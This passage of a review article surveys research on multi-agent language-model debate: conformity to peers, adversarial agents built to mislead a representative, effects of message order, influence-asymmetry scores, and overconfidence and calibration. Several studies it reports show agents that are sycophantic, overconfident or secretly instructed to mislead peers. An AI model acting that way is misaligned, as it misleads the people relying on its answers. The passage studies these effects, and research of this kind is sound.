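
Ko and colleagues varied the adversaries' ability by changing the model that wrote their messages, without telling the representative. The representative, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 75.0% on BBQ with three copies of itself as adversaries, 69.7% when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the adversaries' arguments, and 67.0% when GPT-4o did.

A single stronger adversary could also lower the 7B model's accuracy more than a copy of itself did. Accuracy at judging whether a request needed a tool dropped from 57.8% to 48.1% when Gemma3-12B replaced the copy as the lone adversary, but on exam questions the largest drop from such a replacement was 2.3 points. The 14B model's accuracy on exam questions barely changed with the choice of lone adversary, staying between 46.5% and 46.9%.

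More capable adversaries weren't always more misleading. On the exam questions, three Qwen2.5-14B adversaries misled both Qwen representatives more than three GPT-4o adversaries did. Ko and colleagues suggest that a message is more persuasive when its style resembles the reader's own. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more to peers labelled as members of their own model family, but that effect came from the label, whereas Ko and colleagues didn't tell the representatives which model had written each message.

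Unlike a debater, the representative never gives a first answer of its own, and its prompt tells it to decide "based on the responses generated by other agents". Some of its deference therefore comes from following instructions. An agent that had already committed to an answer might be harder to persuade.

### Ability against numbers

In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two accounts in 2,600 debates on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and the gender pay gap. In each debate, one or more agents argued for a proposal and one or more argued against it over three turns. After each turn, a neutral agent, always GPT-4o, summarised the discussion and named the most persuasive debater.

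The neutral agent wasn't neutral to begin with. Shown a balanced summary of the arguments on basic income, it favoured the proposal 65% of the time and opposed it 1% of the time. Choi and colleagues therefore ran every match-up both ways round, so that this leaning would help each side equally. Averaging the two versions gives the share of turns that the favoured side won:

| Match-up | Won when arguing for | Won when arguing against | Average |
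|---|---|---|---|
| Two against one, same larger model | 63.5% | 60.6% | 62% |
| One larger model against one smaller | 74.3% | 60.2% | 67% |
| One larger model against two smaller | 66.3% | 57.8% | 62% |
| Two larger models against one smaller | 83.2% | 74.3% | 79% |

A single larger model beat two smaller ones about as often as two models beat one of equal ability. Choi and colleagues also reported partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, which was 0.17 for ability and 0.07 for the number of models on each side.

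Chance makes the comparison even weaker evidence that a majority sways the outcome. The neutral agent had to name one debater, and a random choice among three would land on the majority side 67% of the time. The 62% that two equals achieved is therefore no sign that the neutral agent deferred to the majority. The majority won more often when the ratio grew to four to one and eight to one, but random choices would produce that pattern too. The lone larger model, by contrast, would have won only 33% of turns by chance.

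The size of the effect of ability depends heavily on one pair of models. In the one-against-one debates, Qwen2.5-7B beat Qwen2.5-3B in about 83% of turns. The larger model won only 57% to 63% of turns in the other three pairs: GPT-4o-mini against GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet against Claude 3 Haiku, and Qwen2.5-14B against Qwen2.5-7B. Choi and colleagues attribute the exception to the poor quality of the smallest model's arguments, so Qwen2.5-7B may not have needed to be forceful to win.

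The neutral agent also did nothing irrational, since the topics have no right answers and it was told to pick whoever argued best. The debates do show that a capable agent can win over a listener while outnumbered, which the majority account alone would not predict.

### The last word

No agent speaks last in the standard procedure, but the software has to list the agents' messages in some order, and Du and colleagues' version uses the same order every round. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that order matters by rearranging the messages without changing their wording.

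Their "Truth Last" arrangement puts the agents that hold the right answer at the end of the list. In the treasure-chest example, agent A's 595 would come after the two messages that say 665. Ten copies of a model answered logic puzzles, geometry questions and maths problems, then debated for one round. The abstract gives the gain over ordinary debate as up to 22%, and the detailed results go slightly higher, though only for small models:

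| Accuracy | Ordinary debate | Truth Last | Most shared answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 65.2% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| qwen-plus, logic | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

Truth Last measures how much an answer's position in the list affects the score, but it can't be used in practice because someone would need to know the right answer already to arrange the agents that way. With the same ten answers, putting the right ones last raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 23 points. The gain for GPT-4o-mini and qwen-plus was at most about four points on any task.

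In a harsher test, Zhang and colleagues collected, for a few questions, 40 agents with the right answer and 40 with a wrong one. They listed one group first, then added agents from the second group after it. Adding 20 agents was enough to shift the result by 50%, although the first group was twice as large. The effect occurred with both right and wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that the last messages are closest to the point where the agent starts writing, but the experiment doesn't establish the mechanism. The result is compatible with the finding that early speakers can anchor a debate in which agents take turns, because the first message in such a debate influences what later agents write. In this test, all the messages already existed when the software ordered them.

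For cases where the correct answer is unknown, Zhang and colleagues propose Multi-Agent Debate Consistency, or MADC. It scores each agent by how many others share its answer, then orders the messages so that the most widely shared answer comes last. MADC improved on ordinary debate by 0 to 9.6 points, though sometimes this made up for only part of the loss from debating. On the logic puzzles, a simple vote over separate attempts by Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.0%, higher than both ordinary debate and MADC.

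MADC gives the majority, which already has the most votes, the most influential position as well. This helps when the majority is right. But in the treasure-chest panel, it would put the two wrong answers last and A, the only agent with the right answer, first, where it has the least influence.

### Measuring dominance

Each of these experiments deliberately makes one agent more forceful. To find out whether an agent dominates a debate without that intervention, researchers need a way to infer influence from the record of which agents moved towards which others' positions. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) presented such a method at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*.

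Their main debates concern political statements and city planning. Agents play American senators, or stakeholders based on interviews from Miami, and state a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in each of up to five rounds. The influence of agent $a$ is

$I_a = \sum_{b \neq a} \sum_{t=2}^{T} q_b^t \cdot 1[\,|x_b^t - x_a^{t-1}| < |x_b^{t-1} - x_a^{t-1}|\,]$

Here $x_b^t$ is the position of agent $b$ in round $t$, and the bracket equals 1 if $b$ has moved closer to $a$'s position from the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The weight $q_b^t$ is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives to $b$'s reasoning, so an unexplained change of mind adds little. On multiple-choice questions, $a$ gets credit when another agent adopts the option $a$ chose in the previous round.

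Dividing each agent's count by the total gives its share of the influence, $p_a$. The asymmetry score is

$\text{asymmetry} = 1 - H(p)/\log A$, where $H(p) = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$

and $A$ is the number of agents. $H$ is the entropy of the shares, which is largest, at $\log A$, when they are all equal.

In an example with three agents, every move gets full marks for reasoning, so the counts are whole numbers. If the counts are 6, 1 and 1, the shares of influence are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.736 and log 3 is 1.099, so the asymmetry is 1 − 0.736/1.099, or about 0.33. If the counts are 3, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.082, and the asymmetry is about 0.015. Because an agent with three quarters of the influence produces a score of only about a third, a reader who takes 0.33 to mean "mildly uneven" will underestimate the imbalance.

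In the treasure-chest rounds, when A persuades B and C of the right answer, the counts are 2, 0 and 0, and the asymmetry is 1, the maximum. When A instead adopts the answer that B and C both held, each of them gets one credit, and the counts of 0, 1 and 1 give an asymmetry of 0.37. That is higher than in the case where one agent has three quarters of the influence. Anyone using the score to look for dominance therefore has to check the individual shares too.

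### What the score picks up

As a check, Pitre and colleagues instructed one GPT-4o agent to act as a dictator in political debates. Inverse asymmetry, which is higher when influence is more even, fell by 83%. Their other process measures fell by 26% to 34%: engagement (whether agents revise their positions for stated reasons), responsiveness (whether they move towards one another) and balance (whether they converge gradually). Agents that stubbornly kept their positions barely changed inverse asymmetry, but agents that agreed without evidence lowered it by 42%, so a low score can also come from excessive agreeableness.

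Pitre and colleagues then asked people to judge which of two debates had the better deliberation, using 60 pairs for each subject. People preferred the debate with more evenly spread influence in 70% to 76% of city-planning comparisons and 65% to 70% of political ones, depending on the model. Whether a debate had reached consensus predicted their choice only 51% to 57% of the time, and its length predicted it no better than chance. With 60 pairs, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The researchers also told people to consider how fairly influence was shared, so some of this preference was built into the task.

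When agents played complementary roles such as sceptic and verifier on 100 exam questions, more even influence correlated with more correct answers (rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.55). Among debates that began with a wrong majority, 74% of those with high process scores ended with the right answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores.

This doesn't prove that preventing dominance helps panels recover from their mistakes. A panel can recover from a wrong majority only if an agent changes its answer, and two of the process measures, engagement and responsiveness, go up when agents do that. So a panel that never corrects its first mistake scores low on both almost by definition. Accuracy also levelled off or declined at the highest values of several measures, which suggests that a panel can be too willing to revise. The dictator appeared only in political debates, which have no right answers,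 so the experiment couldn't show whether dominance makes a panel less accurate.

The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. The framework assumes that every participant should have an equal say, which makes sense for stakeholders in a planning dispute. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that uneven influence can be desirable when one agent has the right answer.

In the political debates, influence was more evenly spread in larger panels. Average inverse asymmetry was 0.66 with three agents, 0.80 with five and 0.84 with seven, so the small panels that most debate experiments use may be the easiest for one agent to dominate. Panels that mixed models scored 0.72, compared with 0.78 for panels made up of copies of one model. That would fit with Choi and colleagues' finding that more capable agents sway others, though a gap that small could have other causes.

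A high influence count still doesn't prove that an agent influenced anyone, because agent A gets the same credit whether it persuades agent B or B finds its own mistake. Pitre and colleagues ran no control in which agents reconsidered their answers without debate, which would have shown how often they changed their answers anyway.

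## The case that most agreement is not caused by social pressure

Language models change many of their answers when they reconsider alone, so pressure from a majority or a forceful peer cannot explain every change. A third account of convergence starts from this fact and attributes less of the agreement to influence. Its supporters argue that discussion adds little accuracy beyond a vote over the agents' first answers, and that agents would reach much of their agreement without reading one another. These claims need separate evidence, because agents could copy one another constantly without changing the panel's accuracy.

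### Why debate might not change accuracy

*Debate or Vote* supports the claim about accuracy with a mathematical model. Each agent in the model holds a positive number for each possible answer and is more likely to give an answer with a larger number. With 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, it answers correctly 3/5 of the time. (The agent draws probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 3 and 2, then uses them to draw an answer, which gives 3/5 on average.) In each debate round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number each time that answer appears among the latest answers, including its own.

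Suppose an agent's numbers add up to $S$ and its chance of answering correctly is $p$. It reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. Its new chance is

$p' = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}$

If the agents it reads have the same average chance of being right as it does, the expected value of $c$ is $np$, so

$E[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A particular debate may strengthen or weaken an agent's belief in the right answer, but on average these changes cancel out.

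To see what this means for a vote, take three identical agents that start with the numbers 3 and 2 and have only two answers to choose from:

| Right answers in the first round | How often this happens | Each agent's new chance of being right | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% | 84.4% |
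| Weighted average | | 60.0% | 64.2% |

A single agent is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over three agents' first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote's accuracy falls slightly to 64.2% because the agents have all read the same messages and now tend to be wrong together. Adding two agents instead of holding the debate would raise the vote's accuracy to 68.3%.

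With more than two options, a large enough panel will almost always vote for the right answer if that is each agent's most likely answer, even if each agent gives it less than half the time. By the same logic, a large panel will almost always be wrong if a wrong answer is the most likely one.

The martingale result depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. It therefore can't show that arguments have no effect in real debates. The condition about average beliefs also fits copies of one model better than a mixed panel, where reading the others' answers should, on average, make a strong agent worse and weaker agents better. *Debate or Vote* covers mixed panels with a separate result about a group-level measure.

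The model still includes social influence. Its agents move towards their peers' answers only because the peers gave them, which is conformity in the sense used here. So the theorem explains why conformity might leave accuracy unchanged on average, but not how much agreement would form without conformity.

### Voting and debating on real questions

The experiments in *Debate or Vote* used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, on seven question sets. They compared several debate formats with a vote over the same number of first answers:

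| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate format | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote over first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The best debates beat a single agent by two to eight points, but a vote without discussion did even better. Results were similar for the larger Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school maths, where the vote scored 94.3% and the best debates 94.0%.

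The averages combine some very different results, though. On arithmetic, a vote among the Qwen2.5-7B agents was right 99% of the time before debating and 67% after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses. A single agent scored 81%. The belief model doesn't explain why a panel would score lower than one of its own members, so these debates must have damaged the answers in some other way. On common-sense questions, the same agents improved from 83.0% to 85.7% after two rounds. When the agents took on roles such as doctor and psychologist for a medical exam, the best debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote.

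One variation made agents conform more. If an agent's answer matched the previous round's majority, the software kept that answer for the next round. The Qwen agents' average accuracy in two-round debates rose from 73.3% to about 76%, almost as high as the plain vote. If conformity were the main problem with debate, this change should have lowered accuracy.

Another variation froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised the average to about 83%. No one could use this in practice, since it requires knowing the answers. It also slightly overstates how well debate works, because agents get several guesses and keep only the correct ones. But it shows that a panel could beat a vote by a good margin if something helped its agents recognise right answers.

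### How many flips need peers

Hao and colleagues address the claim about agreement more directly. Their main sample has 5,200 cases, each pairing one GPT-4o agent with one exam question on which the copies disagreed. Sorting the cases by how the agent responded alone, to its peers' answers, and to their answers with reasons gives these shares:

| Behaviour | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
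| Kept it when alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after also seeing the reasons | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when alone, 960 (29.3%) switched after seeing only their peers' answers. Hao and colleagues call this "strict conformity". Instability was about twice as common as strict conformity, even though the sample contains only contested questions.

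However, the sorting method favours the view that most agreement is not caused by social pressure. It counts an agent that changes its answer when alone as unstable, regardless of what the agent does in the debate. Such an agent might move from B to C when alone but from B to D after reading its peers' answers, in which case the peers determined its final answer. Of the 2,436 changes agents made after seeing their peers' answers, 55% came from agents that also changed when alone, but these agents didn't always choose the same answer both times. The true share of peer influence is therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

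Debate did not improve the group's vote any more than reconsidering alone did. Over all 4,900 questions in the study, a vote over the agents' first answers was 76.2% accurate. Accuracy rose to 77.35% after agents reconsidered alone and to the same figure after a full debate, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and spoiled it on another 107. Individual agents did benefit, with accuracy on contested questions of 45.9% after debate and 42.2% after reconsidering alone, but their gains and losses cancelled out in the vote.

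Strict conformity wasn't especially harmful either. It turned 349 wrong answers right and 295 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 316 cases. Hao and colleagues tried to prevent it by prompting the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer to think independently. In that group, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points and helpful adoption by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change.

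### Agreement without discussion

Agents can change their answers often without reaching agreement, because they can change them in opposite directions. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured agreement directly. Seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow throughout, the panel was unanimous 39.5% of the time before debating and 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

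Shu then reran the first debate round with parts of it missing. These are the results for the 280 pieces of code that had usable answers in every condition:

| Condition | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| First judgments | 43.2% |
| Second look with no peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Full debate | 93.9% |

About four fifths of the increase in unanimity occurred when the judges looked at the code again. Showing them real verdicts without reasons accounted for all but 4.3 points of the rest. Adding the reasons produced those last points, but this may not reflect persuasion, because the reasons also made the prompt longer. Shu doesn't establish why a second look has such a large effect on seven different models. The judges may have corrected careless mistakes. There were only two possible verdicts, and the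 panel's majority was already right on more than nine pieces of code in ten, so judges who corrected their mistakes would have ended up agreeing.

After real debates, Shu found that 96.3% of flips went towards the majority of the judge's peers, but this isn't strong evidence of conformity. Most flips by judges that saw no peers must have gone the same way, or unanimity couldn't have nearly doubled in the control.

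When judges saw random verdicts, 89.5% of flips went towards the majority, but this is weak evidence of conformity. Shu set each random verdict to "correct" with a probability of 82%, to match how often the judges themselves gave that verdict. With six such verdicts, the majority would be "correct" about 99% of the time, ties aside. A judge that ignored its peers and merely became more lenient on a second look would therefore almost always appear to follow them. Unanimity was lower with random verdicts than with no peers, which is better evidence that the judges took some account of what they saw.

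The results also exclude most of the cases where the judges were closely divided. Shu had to drop a piece of code whenever any judge's response couldn't be read as a verdict, which removed 277 of the 600 after one round. Of these, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Peer influence should matter most in close splits, so the control results may not hold there. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in most of the failures, but unanimity still jumped when it was removed from the panel.

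Whatever its cause, unanimity after debate was a poor sign of accuracy. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them, so anyone using disagreement as a warning of error would have to look at the first judgments.

### Replacing peers with irrelevant text

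A debate also gives agents more text to read, which could make them change their answers whatever its content. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten copies of a small model. Agents either read one another's reasoning as usual, read reasoning about unrelated problems, or revised their answers alone. Agreement here is the average share of agents that gave the team's most common answer.

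| | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, unrelated text | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
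| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Debate was less accurate than revising alone in every row, although both Llama differences could be due to chance, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In five of the six rows, agents did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the problem at hand. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated text was still sound reasoning, so agents may have picked up useful calculation steps from it. Even so, the result does not suggest that the content of the peers' arguments helped.

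Some of the answers behind the 20.7% in Ministral's collapse on maths may have been unfinished rather than wrong. Agents had to fit each maths answer into 350 tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the same limit made Ministral run out of space on the exam questions after reading its peers' responses, and they raised it for the exams but not for the maths.

Qwen's teams agreed 8 to 11 points more after debating than after revising alone, and Llama's agreed 16 to 21 points more. Extra thinking time can't account for these differences, so the experiment counts against a deflationary view of agreement, even though it supports the deflationary view of accuracy. Compared with revising alone, debating made Ministral's teams no more unanimous on exams and considerably less so on maths.

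### Newer models that rarely change their minds

Agents in Qian's opinion debates rarely changed their answers, keeping their first option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the panel. Qian drew panels of two or three agents from three line-ups: three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra; GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol; and Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

Qian also varied how agreeable the agents were told to be. Agents told to seek common ground strongly agreed with at least 70% of the messages they answered, while those told to test each position strongly agreed with fewer than 20%. The instructions hardly affected the agents' answers, which changed in only 4% to 5% of turns in the two-member panels. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion, the other agent switched options in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

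One reason may be that an agent favors an answer more strongly once it has given it. Qwen3.8-27B assigned its eventual choice a probability of 46% when it saw only the question, and 93% when it also saw that it had already chosen that option. This fits Ni and Zou's finding that a model from the same family gave in far more often when it could not see its first answer.

However, high retention doesn't mean that these agents would resist a peer who disagreed. With no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, and an agent that already shares its peers' view has no reason to switch. In the few turns where an agent strongly agreed with a peer who had just pushed back, it usually switched.

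Qian found surprisingly few changes, given that GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers without any peers. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Qian counted every debate, while Hao and colleagues looked only at questions on which the copies disagreed, about a fifth of the set, where agents are presumably least sure of their answers. The questions also differ, since a model can find a mistake when it reworks an exam question but not when it reconsiders a question about social or political views.

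The choice of model matters at least as much. When Shu's seven judges reconsidered the same code after seeing the same kind of messages, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts, Kimi-K2.6 2.3%, GPT-4o-mini 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1%. The ranking was almost identical when the peers' verdicts were random, so it probably reflects each model's steadiness rather than its response to a good argument. Newer models aren't always steadier. When alone, a December 2025 version of Qwen3-Plus changed its contested exam answers about twice as often as GPT-4o. Running the GPT-5.6 models on the same exam questions would help separate the model's effect from the task's.

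### Weakening sycophancy from the inside

If agents converge because they are too agreeable, making them less agreeable should keep them from converging. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state while it runs to strengthen or weaken a tendency. They let three agents talk with no set topic, converted each block of ten rounds into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how far the conversation moved from its start. In unmodified runs of 1,000 rounds, the second half stayed close in meaning to the opening, and separate conversations also stayed close to one another.

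Steering against sycophancy did not reliably increase the range of meanings. Twelve other changes also failed to do so, including mixing models from different families and varying how randomly the models chose their words. A single model that read only its own output showed a similar pattern of early movement followed by slowing, so the narrowing doesn't require a second agent. Kong and colleagues suspect that text generation itself causes the narrowing, because each message makes the themes already in the conversation more likely to return.

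This is only indirect evidence about debate, because the agents had no question to answer and their conversations kept returning to the same themes, which is different from a panel settling on one answer. Most of the modified conditions also had only three runs of 200 rounds each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from steering.

### What peers still change

Batra and colleagues reply most directly to the deflationary account. For their three small models, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over a control in which the models reflected for the same number of rounds without seeing peers' messages. The increase must therefore come from those messages rather than from extra time to think. Debate was only about one point more accurate than a vote for two of the models, and the third model's gain could be due to chance.

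Shared errors like these make voting less useful. If $r$ is the average correlation between three agents' errors, a standard formula counts their votes as $3/(1 + 2r)$ independent votes. That is 3 when their errors are unrelated, 1.5 when $r$ is 0.5, and 1 when they always fail together. In debates of up to twelve rounds, Batra and colleagues' three agents together counted as close to one independent vote, while agents that reflected separately stayed noticeably more independent.

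In Batra and colleagues' early-answer test, agents that changed their answers during a debate had settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning much more often than agents that changed their answers alone. A gap of 16 to 41 points, depending on the model, remained when the comparison included only questions on which agents changed answers in both conditions. If debate only gave agents a chance to reconsider, the changes they made in it should look like the changes they make alone.

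Hao and colleagues' own data also contain evidence of strong influence. When they set the answers of four peers, GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In natural debates, 49.2% of the agents that started out wrong and didn't change their answer when alone had no correct peer, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. Peers may therefore have little effect on average because they rarely have the right answer, rather than because agents ignore them.

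The reasons a peer gives also affect agreement, contrary to the belief model in *Debate or Vote*. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no argument and 87.0% of the time when the peer gave a plausible false one. With the same material, adding the argument raised adoption from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce, but an agent that only counted votes would have adopted the answer equally often with or without the argument.

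The evidence for the deflationary account is strongest on accuracy. In both experiments that compared group accuracy, reconsidering alone did at least as well as debate, and debate's advantages over a plain vote were small or confined to certain subjects. The account's claim about agreement holds for only some panels. Reconsidering alone produced most of the unanimity among Shu's judges and nearly all of it among Shao's reasoning agents on the card task, but most of the agreement in Shao's chat-mode groups depended on the discussion.

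That kind of influence may reflect a judgment about the peer's reliability rather than social pressure. Batra and colleagues varied how the prompt described a message's author, and in all three models a stated track record affected the agent's preference more than a professional title did. A track record would matter a great deal to an agent trying to judge how likely its peer was to be right, but would be of little use to one that only wanted to avoid standing out.

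## Whether the confident agent deserves to be followed

In an ordinary debate, nobody tells the agents how often their peers have been right before, so an agent must judge its peers by their reasons and by how confident they sound. Whether it should follow the most confident peer depends on how well confidence predicts accuracy.

### What a claim of 95% is worth

When agents err independently and a question has two possible answers, the correct way to combine their opinions is to weight each one by its log-odds:

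$\text{weight} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of being right. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and the weight rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1.

Suppose one agent gives the wrong answer and claims to be 95% sure, while two others give the right answer and claim 60% each:

| | Weight for the wrong answer | Weight for the right answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
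| All three claims are accurate | 2.94 | 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.81 | Wrong answer |
| The first agent is really right 60% of the time | 0.41 | 0.81 | Right answer |

In the first row, the panel acted rationally. An agent should outvote two that are right 60% of the time if its own accuracy is above about 69%, and this one really is right 95% of the time. It happened to be wrong on this question. In the second row, a panel that believed the claim of 95% would give the agent seven times the weight its accuracy justifies.

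### How confidence behaves during a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found a way to detect overconfidence without knowing the right answers. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions between models from early 2025 or before, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each debater gave three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should add up to 100% and average 50%.

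The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the agents wrote before seeing any opposing argument, and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

A strong model may have good reason to expect to beat a weak one, so Prasad and Nguyen also made models debate copies of themselves. When the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, the models' confidence in winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When it gave the odds as exactly even, confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise to three points, although they still started at 67%.

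The debate format may explain some of the overconfidence. Each agent stated its chances of winning before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so it had always read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. But that difference was the same in every round, so it doesn't readily explain why confidence kept rising.

These figures measure the agents' confidence that they would win, not that they were right, and the agents had to defend the side they were given. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check the agents' predictions of winning against the results, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The experiment shows that arguing a case can make a model more confident in it, but a panel answering factual questions might behave differently.

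In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested confidence on questions with known answers. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, in the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim in 1,950 examples from six datasets. They answered alone, then again after reading one another's arguments.

The agents' second-round confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with being right, but 0.69 with their first-round confidence. They mostly carried their confidence over from the first round, whether or not they were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence about 61% of the time after the discussion, compared with 54% before it and 50% by chance.

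The highest confidence scores were especially misleading. Verdicts with a stated confidence between 60% and 70% were right 62.9% of the time, but those at 90% or above were right only about 58%. The log-odds calculation gives a stated confidence of 90% a weight of 2.2, when the weight matching 58% accuracy is 0.32.

Agents couldn't have done much better by judging how good an argument looked. Ji scored 3,000 of the agents' explanations on measures such as coherence and informativeness, and no measure correlated with correctness more strongly than 0.21 in either direction. Explanations that added more new material were right less often, perhaps because agents wrote them for harder examples.

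The agents also made many of the same mistakes, with an average correlation of about 0.67 between two agents' errors. By the formula for independent votes, the three agents were worth about 1.3 independent ones. Two agreeing agents therefore shouldn't get the full 0.81 from the example, even if each one's claim of 60% is accurate. All three were copies of one model reading the same evidence, so a mixed panel might have more independent opinions and more informative confidence scores.

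### The case for showing confidence

A panel could also perform poorly because its best agent has no way to show that its answer is more reliable. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, found that when only one of two debaters started with the right answer, both ended with it in fewer than half of the debates on two question sets. They therefore attached a confidence score from 0 to 100 to every message and told the agents to pay special attention to it.

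They obtained the score in two ways, either by asking the model for a number or by calculating one from the probabilities that the model had given to the words of its answer. Before the debates, they fitted a correction for each model on separate questions. The most reliable version was Platt scaling:

$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(As + B)$

Here $s$ is the raw score, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and $A$ and $B$ are the values that best match the model's record. If an agent is right 60% of the time when it reports 95, its peers should see a score close to 60. The first agent in the worked example needed this correction.

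The table shows accuracy when the agents stated their own confidence and the software applied Platt scaling:

| | Better agent alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B** | | | |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 62.8% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Exam questions | 82.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
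| Competition maths | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| **GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4** | | | |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 76.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 71.8% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Exam questions | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Competition maths | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

Confidence scores raised accuracy by three to five points in every comparison. Some of that gain came from how the software settled disagreements. When two agents disagree, there is no majority, so the ordinary debate picked an answer at random, while the version with confidence scores took the more confident agent's answer.

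But the confidence scores also affected the agents' own answers. Llama answered 82.0% of exam questions correctly alone, 76.7% after an ordinary debate and 83.1% after a debate with confidence scores. In ordinary debates, a weaker partner's arguments had led Llama to abandon right answers, and the confidence scores mostly prevented this.

Calibrating the confidence scores had less effect than including them. Uncalibrated stated confidence beat the ordinary debate in seven of the eight rows. The further effect of calibration on accuracy ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of nearly five.

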